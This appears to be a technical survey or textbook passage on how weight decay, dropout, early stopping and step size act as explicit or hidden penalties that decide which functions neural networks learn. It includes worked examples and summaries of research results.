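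If we minimise the sum of squared errors plus λR(f) in this example, the solution is still a tent whose sides continue past the outer points. Its height is exactly 1 − λ at the middle point and λ/2 at the other two. At λ = 0.1 the heights are 0.9 and 0.05, so the sides have a slope of 0.85. At λ = 2/3 the tent becomes a flat line at 1/3, the mean of the training outputs, and it stays there for any larger λ.

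The penalty doesn't always single out one function. Through the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), we can fit either 2 max(0, x − 1.5), with one unit, or max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2), with two. The slope rises from 0 to 2 in both functions, so both have a penalty of 2, but at x = 1.5 they predict 0 and 0.5. Whenever the data bend the same way at neighbouring points, the slope can change gradually or abruptly between them with the same penalty. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, using a very small penalty coefficient. Both networks reached the lowest possible penalty, 4.35, but computed different functions. The preference for few units is therefore weaker than it first appears, because a solution with few units can have the same penalty as others that use many.

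### More inputs

With several inputs, each ReLU unit folds the function along a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. The cost of a network's function is again the steepness of its units added up. The difficulty is to read this sum from the function itself. Ongie, Soudry and Srebro (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, solved this with the Radon transform, which records the integral of a function over every hyperplane and which also underlies computed tomography. For d inputs, the cost depends on the total absolute size of

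ℛ (−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f,

where ℛ is the Radon transform and Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in each input direction. For a finite network, this expression is zero except at the hyperplanes where units switch on, and there it recovers the steepness of each unit up to a constant.

The formula is simplest if the network has a skip connection, an unpenalised linear term from input to output. Straight lines and flat planes then have zero penalty, and for one input the penalty reduces to the total change of slope. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) uses this version.

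Weight decay penalises a single fold equally whether the function has one input or a thousand, but a function that curves in every direction needs folds in every direction. Ongie and colleagues' guarantee for smooth functions of d inputs requires more than d + 1 integrable derivatives, so at least twelve for ten inputs. Weight decay in a network with one hidden layer therefore favours functions whose sharp changes run along a few directions. This preference suits data in which only some combinations of the inputs matter.

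A representer theorem shows that a search over an infinite space of functions has a solution of a simple finite form. Parhi and Nowak (2020) gave one for this kind of network in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*. Ongie and Parhi prove a version in which some function with at most N ReLU units and a skip connection minimises the loss plus λR(f) on N training points, provided the points are distinct and varied enough to determine a linear function. A network with N hidden units can therefore reach the same minimum as an infinitely wide one, but N units in many dimensions can still be far too many for a person to interpret.

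We can also change the penalty on functions by changing the penalty on weights. In *Sampling Theory for Super-Resolution with Implicit Neural Representations*, Najaf and Ongie (2025) studied networks that represent an image as a function of position. They allow the length ‖w‖ of a unit's incoming weights to be replaced by another measure of size, η(w), that doubles when w doubles. By the same rescaling argument, the penalty becomes a sum of |a| · η(w) over units, so the choice of η determines which kinds of unit are penalised most. They proved that, for suitable choices of η, training recovers certain simple images exactly from a limited number of low-frequency measurements, provided it reaches the minimum.

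### More layers

Depth changes which functions weight decay prefers. If L numbers multiply to p, the average of their squares is smallest when they all have the same size, where it equals |p|^(2/L). With two layers this is |p|, as above. With four it is √|p|, which rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so one large value gets a smaller penalty than several small ones with the same total size.

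The effect can be calculated exactly in linear networks, which multiply their input by L matrices in turn and have no ReLUs. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights averaged over layers, the smallest penalty that can produce a given overall matrix is the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With two layers, a matrix with singular values 2 and 0 has the same minimum penalty as one with singular values 1 and 1, namely 2. With four layers, the first matrix's minimum penalty falls to about 1.41, while the second's stays at 2. As L grows, the minimum penalty approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the matrix's rank. This holds for fully connected layers. In convolutional linear networks, the same penalty favours maps with few nonzero Fourier components.

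For deep ReLU networks there is no formula as explicit as the one for a single hidden layer. Ongie and Parhi instead establish general properties of the cost for fully connected networks whose biases carry no penalty. One of these is a lower bound. Suppose that in some region the k largest singular values of the network's Jacobian, the matrix that relates small changes in the input to changes in the output, have the product P. Then

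R(f) ≥ k · P^(2/(kL)).

For a very deep network, the right-hand side is close to k whenever P is positive. The penalty is therefore at least about k for a function that responds to changes in k independent input directions. This extends the low-rank preference of linear networks to nonlinear ones, though only as a lower bound.

The weight-decay penalty on a function computed by a deep network doesn't behave like an ordinary norm. Under a norm, the average of two functions of size 1 has size at most 1. In a four-layer linear network, the matrix that keeps only the first coordinate of its input has penalty 1, and so does the matrix that keeps only the second. Their average halves both coordinates and has penalty 2√½, or about 1.41. Ongie and Parhi prove that the penalty also fails to be a norm in ReLU networks with more than two layers, at least two inputs and at least two outputs. The functions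 with finite penalty form a quasi-Banach space, in which the size of a sum can exceed the sum of the sizes by up to a constant factor. So when two different solutions have the same penalty, weight decay can favour either of them over a blend. It remains open whether some ordinary norm matches the penalty up to constant factors.

Some functions also have a finite penalty with three layers but an infinite one with two. In Najaf and Ongie's experiments, deeper networks with weight decay were better at recovering images made of constant patches, which suggests a bias towards such images. But no one has yet proved that this bias follows from the penalty.

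### How decay shrinks predictions

Weight decay affects some parts of a network's predictions more than others. The simplest case is a network whose hidden layers no longer change, so that only the last, linear layer learns. Its inputs are the features, the numbers that the hidden layers produce for each example. Let K be the matrix of inner products between the features of every pair of training examples, and Y the training outputs. With squared error and an L2 penalty of strength λ on the last layer, the predictions on the training examples are

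K(K + λI)⁻¹ Y.

Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of outputs across the examples, and its eigenvalue k measures how strongly the features express that pattern. The formula multiplies each pattern by k/(k + λ). With λ = 1, a pattern with eigenvalue 9 keeps 90 per cent of its size, and one with eigenvalue 1/9 keeps 10 per cent. So the penalty mostly suppresses patterns that the features express weakly.

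*Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses this formula as a starting point for studying features that change during training. With a linear last layer, predictions are proportional to that layer's weights, so decay on its own shrinks every pattern by the same percentage. The paper wrongly claims that decay alone shrinks strongly expressed patterns fastest. When decay is balanced against the fit to the data, strongly expressed patterns shrink proportionally less because the loss restores them more easily.

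Weight decay has a different effect when the features are also learned. Li and Huang model this by treating the features on the training examples as free variables with their own L2 penalty, of strength μ. The two penalties together are equivalent to a penalty of √(λμ) times the sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix. With a loss of half the squared error, the solution subtracts √(λμ) from each singular value of Y and sets any that would become negative to zero. If √(λμ) is 1, patterns in the training outputs with singular values 5 and 0.5 become 4 and 0. With fixed features, the weaker pattern would shrink but not disappear. This model doesn't describe what happens on new inputs, because a real network's features can't be set freely for each example.

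### When features change during training

In the kernel regime, where a network's features are effectively fixed, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) ends at the zero-loss weights closest to the starting weights θ₀. Training with an anchored penalty, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², leads to the same weights as λ shrinks to zero. Ordinary weight decay pulls towards zero instead of θ₀, so even very weak decay leads to the same weights as unpenalised training only if the weights start at zero.

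Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, prove that this agreement no longer holds once the network learns features. Their smallest example is the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x with one training point, (1, 1), so the loss is zero wherever θ₁θ₂ = 1. If the weights start at (2, 0), gradient flow ends at about (2.06, 0.49), because it keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant. A vanishing anchored penalty selects the zero-loss point closest to the start, which is about (2.11, 0.47). Vanishing weight decay selects (1, 1). All three settings compute the same function in this model, but in a larger network, weights that agree on every training example can give different predictions elsewhere.

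With a weak penalty, the divergence happens in two stages. The weights first move quickly to almost the same place as they would without a penalty, then drift slowly along the set of zero-loss solutions, where only the penalty moves them. A short run can therefore end near the gradient-flow solution and a long run near the minimum-penalty solution, even if their settings are otherwise identical. The drift sometimes helps. Whittle and colleagues link it to grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted the training data. They expect it to do harm when the starting weights come from useful pretraining.

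The proposed replacement, geodesic ridge, measures distance along curved paths instead of straight lines. Gradient flow towards a given solution moves within a curved surface in parameter space. Geodesic ridge adds two squared distances. The first is the length of the shortest path within that surface from θ₀ to a point with the same training outputs as θ. The second is the distance from that point to θ along paths that keep those outputs fixed. In the kernel regime the surface is flat, and the sum reduces to the anchored penalty. Even when features change, the solution is still the gradient-flow solution as the strength of the geodesic penalty goes to zero.

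Geodesic ridge takes too much computation for real networks. Arc ridge, a proposed substitute, is the squared length of the path that the weights actually take during training, and computing it requires only one running total. Its gradient points along the path, so it can slow training without pushing the weights off the path. Under exact gradient flow, it is equivalent to early stopping.

The experiments compared the penalties on two pretrained models, one that estimates age from photographs of faces and one that predicts review scores from text. At high strength, weight decay and the anchored penalty raised test error sharply, while arc ridge raised it only mildly. At low strength, combined with early stopping, all three performed about equally well. The results support the claim that strong decay can damage pretrained features, but they don't show that arc ridge beats well-tuned early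 stopping. Geodesic ridge also doesn't make the bias easier to interpret, because it preserves whatever function gradient flow would have reached without identifying a property of that function.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, a single output, and fixed limits on how sensitive the training outputs are to the weights. Because ReLU isn't smooth, the proof doesn't directly cover the ReLU networks for which the representation cost has an exact formula.

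### Where the theorems stop

Representation costs describe the best possible solution of the penalised problem, but training may not find it. The penalised loss is not convex in the weights, even though the equivalent problem over functions is convex for one hidden layer. The one-dimensional networks of Savarese and colleagues reached the lowest cost, but that is limited evidence about larger networks.

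Plain training without an explicit penalty also may not produce a function with low representation cost. Gradient descent with a large learning rate η can settle only at flat minima, where the sharpness is at most 2/η. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that flatness limits only a weighted version of the representation cost, in which a unit counts for little if it is active on few training examples. When inputs have many dimensions, it is easy to find a direction that isolates a few examples, so a flat solution can contain steep units that each fit a few points. In one of the paper's simulations, gradient descent with a large learning rate had a mean squared error of about 1.105, against 0.055 with an explicit L2 penalty.

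They also prove that, in the worst case, the error of flat solutions falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) for n examples and d inputs, up to a constant. At that rate, a network with 19 inputs needs 1,024 times as much data to halve its error. Solutions with a low representation cost avoid this exponential dependence on the number of inputs.

Modern architectures and optimisers fall mostly outside these results. Rescaling weights that feed into normalisation doesn't change the function, so these weights add nothing to any function's representation cost, and penalising them doesn't affect which functions weight decay prefers. The theorems also don't cover AdamW, since it doesn't minimise an L2-penalised loss. The depth theorems of Ongie and Parhi apply only to fully connected ReLU networks, so they don't establish which transformer functions are preferred as a result of the low rank that decay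 favours in attention layers.

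## Dropout, early stopping and step size as hidden penalties

Weight decay is defined by an explicit penalty. Dropout, early stopping and step size are not, so we have to derive the penalty to find which solutions it favours. The derivation takes a few lines for linear models and gives exact answers, but for neural networks the answers are partial, and sometimes no penalty on the weights can describe what training does.

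### Dropout in linear regression

Suppose a linear model predicts y as w·x, and at each step dropout sets every feature to zero with probability p. It also divides the features it keeps by 1 − p, so that each feature's average value stays the same. Each feature's random multiplier then has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). The expected squared error on an example is the ordinary squared error plus the variance of the noisy prediction. Over the whole training set this gives

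Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ sⱼwⱼ²,

where sⱼ is the sum of feature j's squared values. So dropout amounts to an L2 penalty with a separate coefficient for each feature. At a rate of 0.5, p/(1 − p) is 1, and two features with sums of squares of 1 and 100 get coefficients of 1 and 100.

If the features are uncorrelated, dropout at this rate still halves both weights, because the data also constrain the second weight 100 times more strongly. A plain L2 penalty with coefficient 1 would halve the first weight and reduce the second by only 1 per cent. Changing a feature's units from metres to centimetres would also change the predictions under the L2 penalty, but not under dropout.

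Dropout shrinks the total weight on a piece of information less when several features carry it. A single feature keeps half of its unpenalised weight, while two identical copies together keep two thirds and ten copies keep ten elevenths.

### Dropout in linear classifiers

With the logistic loss, the usual loss for two-class problems, the penalty behaves less like an L2 penalty. Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, studied its exact form. If z is the model's score for an example and z̃ is the score after dropout, the penalty is the average over masks and examples of

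ln cosh(z̃/2) − ln cosh(z/2).

The labels do not appear in it. For one example with two features, both equal to 1, and a dropout rate of 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Weights | Sum of squares | Dropout penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 and 0 | 100 | 0.35 |
| 10 and 5 | 125 | 0.17 |
| 10 and −5 | 125 | 2.67 |

Raising the first weight from 1 to 10 multiplies the L2 penalty by 100, but it raises the dropout penalty only from 0.10 to 0.35, which is its limit however large the weight becomes. Dropout removes the feature on half of the steps, and on those steps the model predicts even odds, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Helmbold and Long prove that the penalty on a single nonzero weight stays below ln 2 for any distribution of inputs. A convex function that starts at zero and rises can't level off like this, so the penalty isn't convex, although the sum of the loss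 and the penalty is.

The penalty isn't monotone either. Adding a second weight of 5 lowers it from 0.35 to 0.17, because the second feature can still support the prediction when the first is dropped. With a second weight of −5 the penalty is about 15 times as high, because dropping the first feature now reverses the prediction. L1 and L2 penalties are the same for both pairs of weights. In this example, dropout favours features that agree over features that offset each other.

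An earlier approximation by Stefan Wager and colleagues missed some of this. They assumed that the noise in the score is small, which gives a weighted L2 penalty that fades as predictions become confident and becomes infinite as the dropout rate approaches 1. Helmbold and Long showed that the exact penalty has neither property. With a single very large weight, for example, the exact penalty is p · ln 2, which grows only in proportion to the dropout rate p.

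### Dropout in hidden layers

Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, derived the penalty for a network with one hidden layer, squared error and dropout on the hidden units. It is

p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖² āⱼ²,

where uⱼ is the vector of unit j's outgoing weights and āⱼ² is the average of its squared output on the training examples. Unlike an L2 penalty, it doesn't change when we rescale a ReLU's incoming and outgoing weights against each other.

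Weight decay acts as an L1 penalty on whole units, so the penalty is the same for one unit as for many identical smaller ones with the same total contribution. Dropout's penalty adds up the squares of the units' contributions, so it favours spreading a contribution over many units. Splitting a contribution equally over 100 units, for example, cuts the penalty a hundredfold.

This also means that a fixed dropout rate has a weaker effect in a wider layer. Arora and colleagues saw this in networks trained to tell handwritten 4s from 7s. They saw a similar pattern when they used a product of two matrices to predict film ratings from the MovieLens collection. The best of the four dropout rates they tried was 0.1 with 30 hidden factors and 0.4 with 190.

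Because the penalty depends on the data, it does not penalise some functions that weight decay would. A unit that is inactive on every training example has āⱼ = 0 and therefore no penalty, however steep it is elsewhere. Arora and colleagues also prove that a small dropout penalty does not in general limit the size of the weights.

Matters get stranger when dropout also acts on the inputs. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, give an example with two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and one output, where every weight is 1 and every bias is 0. For the input (1, −1) both hidden units receive 0, so the network outputs 0. If the target is 8, the squared error is 64. At a rate of 0.5, dropout sometimes removes only the second input, and the network then outputs 8. Across all 16 masks, it outputs 8 once, 4 twice and 0 thirteen times, for an average squared error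 of

(0 + 2 · 16 + 13 · 64)/16 = 54.

The dropout penalty is 54 − 64 = −10, so dropout rewards this weight setting. If the target were 0, the same calculation would give a penalty of +6. A penalty that depends on the target can't be the negative logarithm of a prior on weights, because a prior can't depend on labels the learner hasn't seen.

Helmbold and Long also prove that the dropout penalty can grow exponentially with depth in cases where the L2 penalty grows about linearly, and that raising the dropout rate sometimes lowers the dropout penalty. They question the original explanation of dropout, that it stops units from relying on particular other units (co-adaptation). On some simple datasets where the target is the sum of the inputs, dropout training produces negative weights, so some units offset others. Arora and colleagues defend the original explanation because their penalty favours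 equal contributions from all hidden units. Both results can be right because the set-ups differ, with Arora and colleagues never dropping the inputs.

### Rank control or mere rescaling

Dropout can also have quite different effects depending on how a model is parameterised. In matrix sensing, the task is to recover a large matrix M from a small number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. If the measurement weights are random Gaussian numbers, applying dropout directly to the entries of M gives an ordinary L2 penalty on those entries.

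Arora and colleagues instead write M as a product UVᵀ and drop matching columns of U and V. With the same measurements and d columns, the smallest expected penalty among all factorisations of M is then proportional to

(sum of the singular values of M)² / d.

A matrix with singular values 2 and 0 and a matrix with two singular values of √2 both have an L2 penalty of 4 on their entries. Dropout on the factors penalises the square of the sum of the singular values, which is 4 for the first matrix and 8 for the second, so it favours the first, which has rank one.

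A deep linear network is also a product of matrices, but when it has a single output, dropout on its hidden units only multiplies the least-squares solution by a constant below 1. The product is then a single row, which has at most one nonzero singular value, so there is no choice of rank for the penalty to influence. The dropout rate and the loss alone don't determine which of these effects occurs.

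### The Bayesian reading

Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model whose prior is a distribution over functions. In this interpretation, each random mask gives a sample from an approximation to the posterior, the distribution over networks given the training data. A user can leave dropout on after training, run the network many times on the same input and use the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. The penalty's dependence on the labels is consistent with this interpretation, because the randomness belongs to the posterior, which also depends on the labels.

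In 2016 Ian Osband raised a more serious objection, that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. In linear regression, if the fitted weight is 1 and the input is 1, dropout at a rate of 0.5 gives predictions of 0 and 2 with equal probability, a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation is the same whether the weight was fitted to ten examples or ten million, whereas a real posterior would have narrowed almost to a point with ten million. The spread depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weights, so anyone who reads it as uncertainty has to calibrate the rate first.

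### Dropout in language-model pretraining

BERT and GPT-2, two early transformer language models, used a dropout rate of 0.1, but developers of recent large models have mostly stopped using dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at several dropout rates, showing the models each piece of text only once. The models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training was also worse than using none. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a small LSTM, which is an older recurrent architecture, also did better without dropout, with a validation loss of 5.9 compared with 6.5.

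The penalty view predicts this. In a single pass over the data, every batch is new text, so the training loss estimates the loss on unseen text. There is little overfitting to prevent, so a penalty mostly moves the model away from the best predictor.

The result reverses when data are repeated. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models of about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens. A dropout rate of 0.1 in the MLP layers (the layers between the attention layers) raised the average score on six benchmarks from 46.8 to 51.3 per cent. Increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 instead raised it to 50.0 per cent. Dropout at the same rate in the attention layers stopped the validation loss from rising but barely improved the benchmark scores.

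Noise in the input text has a similar effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. Replacing 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones lowered the best validation loss from 4.015 to 3.841 and delayed it from epoch 16 (the 16th pass through the data) to epoch 28. Replacing the same share with a blank marker helped less (3.910). Chen and colleagues think random tokens help more because the model has to detect which tokens are wrong. Both studies used small models, so they show that dropout can help when data are scarce, but not what rate a large model would need.

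### Early stopping in least squares

Early stopping has an exact equivalent penalty in linear regression. Take a loss of half the mean squared error and start gradient descent from zero. Along an input direction with variance s, each step closes a fraction ηs of the remaining gap to the least-squares weight, where η is the learning rate. After t steps the weight has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ of its final value. An L2 penalty of λ/2 times the squared weight would leave it at s/(s + λ). The two are equal when

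λ = s / ((1 − ηs)⁻ᵗ − 1).

The formula assumes that ηs is below 1. For a learning rate of 0.1 it gives:

| Variance s | Steps t | Share of final weight | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 65% | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 100 | 99.997% | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 63% | 0.058 |

As the variance approaches zero, λ approaches 1/(ηt), which is 1 at step 10 and 0.1 at step 100. This limit, often quoted as the strength of early stopping, describes only the directions that training learns slowly. At step 100 the penalty on the low-variance direction is about 2,000 times the penalty on the high-variance one, so no single L2 penalty gives the same result. Early stopping suppresses the faint patterns in the inputs while leaving the main ones almost unchanged.

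The same formula applies to a network whose features stay fixed, with the eigenvalues of its feature matrix replacing the variances. If the features change during training, the eigenvalues change too. The arc ridge penalty of Whittle and colleagues still describes early stopping in that case, but not in terms of an interpretable property of the function.

Early stopping and dropout don't substitute for each other either. On the MovieLens ratings with 70 factors, Arora and colleagues gave early stopping an unfair advantage by choosing the stopping point on the test set. Its error was still higher, at 0.790 against 0.776 for dropout at a rate of 0.3.

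### When to stop a language model

There is rarely a reason to stop training early unless the training text is repeated. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained transformers on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. At a fixed model size, the validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their minimum in fewer epochs.

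Averaging the outputs of several independently trained models reduced the rise in error late in training and moved the best stopping point later. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that has random fixed features, noiseless targets and as many parameters as examples. In this setting, the part of the error that keeps growing late in training is the variance between models that differ only in their random features, and averaging E models divides this variance by E. The best stopping time therefore depends on whether the model will be averaged with others, as well as on the data.

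The best time to stop also depends on the measure of success. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), a standard model with 1 billion parameters was trained 64 times on the same 1.5 billion tokens. After its validation loss began to rise, the gap between its losses on correct and wrong answers in multiple-choice tests kept widening. The model was getting worse at assigning probabilities but better at picking answers. Gao and colleagues found that their standard model's validation loss began to rise after about 28 epochs, but its benchmark scores only started to fall after about 84. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended training while the benchmark scores were still improving.

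### The penalty from finite steps

In networks, the size of the steps can also affect which solution training reaches. Gradient descent moves in a straight line for the length of each step, so it departs from the path of gradient flow. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin worked out the first correction for this difference in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020). If we expand both paths in powers of the learning rate η and match the terms up to η², gradient descent on L(θ) stays close to gradient flow on

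L(θ) + (η/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖².

The extra term penalises regions where the loss is steep. On a parabola whose curvature times the learning rate is 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the corrected loss, so the corrected loss matches gradient descent more closely.

The gradient is zero at every solution that fits the data perfectly, so the extra term doesn't rank those solutions directly. It only bends the path that leads to them. The model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x from the previous section, with its single training point (1, 1), shows how this can still matter. With a loss of half the squared error,

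‖∇L‖² = (θ₁θ₂ − 1)² (θ₁² + θ₂²).

At a given error, this penalty is smaller when the squared weights are smaller, so the path bends towards the solutions that weight decay produces. From (2, 0), gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 ends at about (1.83, 0.55), part of the way from the gradient-flow solution (2.06, 0.49) to the weight-decay solution (1, 1).

Barrett and Dherin's derivation drops all higher powers of the step size η, so it becomes unreliable when steps are large, particularly at the edge of stability.

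### Cases with no exact penalty

All these derivations are attempts to find a function R of the weights such that training converges to the solution with the smallest R among those that fit the data. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that no useful function of this kind exists even for a single ReLU, max(0, w·x), trained by gradient flow from zero.

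Their proof uses three training examples. The inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), where γ is a positive number, and the targets are 16, 18 and 0. The first two examples force the first two weights to be 5 and −1. The third weight can be anything up to 1, because the ReLU then outputs zero on the third example. The value of γ therefore affects which of the fitting weights training reaches, even though it doesn't change which weights fit. The third weight's approximate final value is −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

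This happens because, early in training, the second weight rises above zero, which makes the ReLU active on the third example. The gradient then pushes the third weight down until the ReLU switches off again, and a larger γ makes that push stronger. Since the set of solutions is the same each time, R would have to be equally small at all three end points. Vardi and Shamir extend this argument to show that R must have the same value at every nonzero w, so it does not favour any nonzero w over another.

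If the activation function is strictly increasing, gradient flow that reaches zero loss converges to exactly the solution closest to the starting weights. For the ReLU this is still roughly true. Vardi and Shamir prove that the final weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data, and in the example with γ = 5 it is only about 0.1 per cent longer. An approximate penalty can therefore still be useful. Vardi and Shamir also suggest looking for penalties that depend on the data in some simple way, as the dropout penalty does.

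Their theorem leaves open whether gradient descent favours small weights or small matrices in some looser sense, and Razin and Cohen found a case where it does the opposite. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) concerns matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries from the known ones. The example is a two-by-two matrix with 1 in both off-diagonal positions, 0 at the bottom right and an unknown entry x at the top left. Its determinant is −1 for any x, so its two singular values always multiply to 1. At x = 0 they are both 1, and every common norm is at its smallest. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is much larger but close to rank one.

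Razin and Cohen write the matrix as a product of two or more square matrices and train these by gradient descent from small random values. The determinant of the product starts positive about half the time, and under gradient flow it can't change sign. When it is positive, the bottom-right entry must approach 0 from above while its product with x stays above about 1, so x grows without limit. Every norm goes to infinity, while one singular value shrinks to 0, bringing the matrix closer to its minimum rank. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) concludes that low rank is probably a more useful description of this bias than a small norm. Low rank has a plain meaning, but the result covers only products of matrices without ReLUs.

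### Explicit penalties that change the implicit bias

Engineers usually combine these techniques with weight decay, and the effects don't simply add up. In *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025) analysed models whose effective coefficients are products of weights. For such models, gradient flow without a penalty minimises a known function of the coefficients that resembles an L2 penalty when the starting weights are large and an L1 penalty when they are small. Weight decay moves this function from L2 towards L1, and the change remains after the decay stops.

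Suppose, for example, that a model predicts c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where c₁ = m₁w₁ and c₂ = m₂w₂, and that its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and target 2. Of the coefficients that fit this example exactly, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest L2 penalty and (0, 1) has the smallest L1 penalty. If both m weights start at 2 and both w weights start at 0, gradient flow ends with coefficients of about (0.39, 0.80), close to the L2 solution.

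Without decay, each m² − w² keeps its starting value of 4. With decay of strength α, it shrinks by a factor of e^(−2αT) over a time T. If αT is 2.3, it falls to about 0.04. If we then turn the decay off and let training finish, the solution is about (0.10, 0.95), which is close to the L1 answer and fits the example exactly. The earlier decay determined which solution training reached, even though the final loss contains no penalty, so inspecting the final training objective would give the wrong idea of the model's bias.

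Jacobs and colleagues tested the idea on larger models. In a matrix-sensing problem, training recovered the true matrix after they switched off weight decay partway through, but not when they did the same with an L1 penalty applied directly to the entries. They also fine-tuned an image transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, turning off weight decay at epoch 150. Its validation accuracy was up to about one percentage point higher than with constant decay when the singular values in the attention layers were similarly concentrated. The theory's assumptions don't strictly hold for attention layers, so this experiment supports the general idea of a lasting effect more than the exact formula.

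## Testing which solutions training prefers

Formulas for hidden penalties cover only fairly simple networks, so researchers also study a network's bias by experiment. In the simplest experiment, they draw the network's weights at random many times, without training it, and count how often each function appears.

### Counting functions in random networks

To count functions, we need a finite set of them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used Boolean functions of seven inputs in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, published in a journal in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Such a function returns 0 or 1 for each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits, so we can write it as a list of 128 output bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If every function were equally likely, 100 million random networks would almost certainly compute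 100 million different functions.

In practice some functions come up again and again. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis measured the complexity K of each function by how well a standard compression algorithm shortens its list of outputs. A list that repeats 01 has a low K, and a list of coin flips has a high one. For ReLU networks, they found that the probability of a function f stays below a limit that falls exponentially with its complexity:

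P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b are constants. The distribution they drew the weights from made little difference.

Earlier evidence didn't prove that the preference for simple functions is why networks generalise, because nobody could vary that preference and watch the effect. Mingard and colleagues varied it using tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off for large inputs. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network from a Gaussian with a standard deviation σ between 1 and 8. Increasing σ weakened the preference for simple functions in tanh networks but hardly changed it in ReLU networks.

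This result is relevant to L2 penalties because a stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower Gaussian prior on the weights, and sampling shows which functions that prior makes likely. In these tanh networks, a narrower Gaussian favours simpler functions. In a ReLU network without bias terms, scaling all the weights by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the output, so the Boolean function stays the same. The evidence about weight decay is indirect, since training with decay searches for one good setting of the weights, while sampling draws from all possible settings.

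Next they trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data. When the target function was simple, networks that started with σ = 1 made far fewer test errors than those with σ = 8. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

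The σ = 8 networks failed because complex functions are so numerous, even though the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable in these networks as the average function. The number of functions roughly doubles with each unit of K, so there are about 2²⁰ times as many at K = 40 as at K = 20. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two groups are equally probable in total, but if it falls only as 2^(−K/2), the complex group is 1,024 times as probable. The σ = 1 networks were close to the first case, with all levels of complexity about equally likely.

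Mingard and colleagues also measured how much the optimiser contributed. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in random networks by the chance that a function at that level fits the training examples. The result closely matched the functions that gradient descent found over 1,000 starts, so in this small setting the optimiser added little to the bias already present in random networks. Mingard and colleagues expect optimisers to matter more in large language models. They also couldn't make the preference for simplicity stronger than at σ = 1, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when that preference is too strong.

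### How the architecture changes the preference

Simple functions are not the default in every architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many kinds of network with two inputs and evaluated each network on a grid of points. One of their complexity measures splits the resulting image into waves and averages their frequencies, weighted by size. A function made of a wave of frequency 1 with size 0.9 and a wave of frequency 10 with size 0.1 has a complexity of 1.9. Swapping the sizes raises it to 9.1.

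ReLU networks with random weights almost always computed functions of low complexity, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with both depth and weight size. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Layer width had no effect.

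These findings suggest that the smaller weights favoured by weight decay produce simpler functions in a plain tanh network. With layer normalisation before each activation, the size of the weights doesn't affect simplicity, as scale invariance implies.

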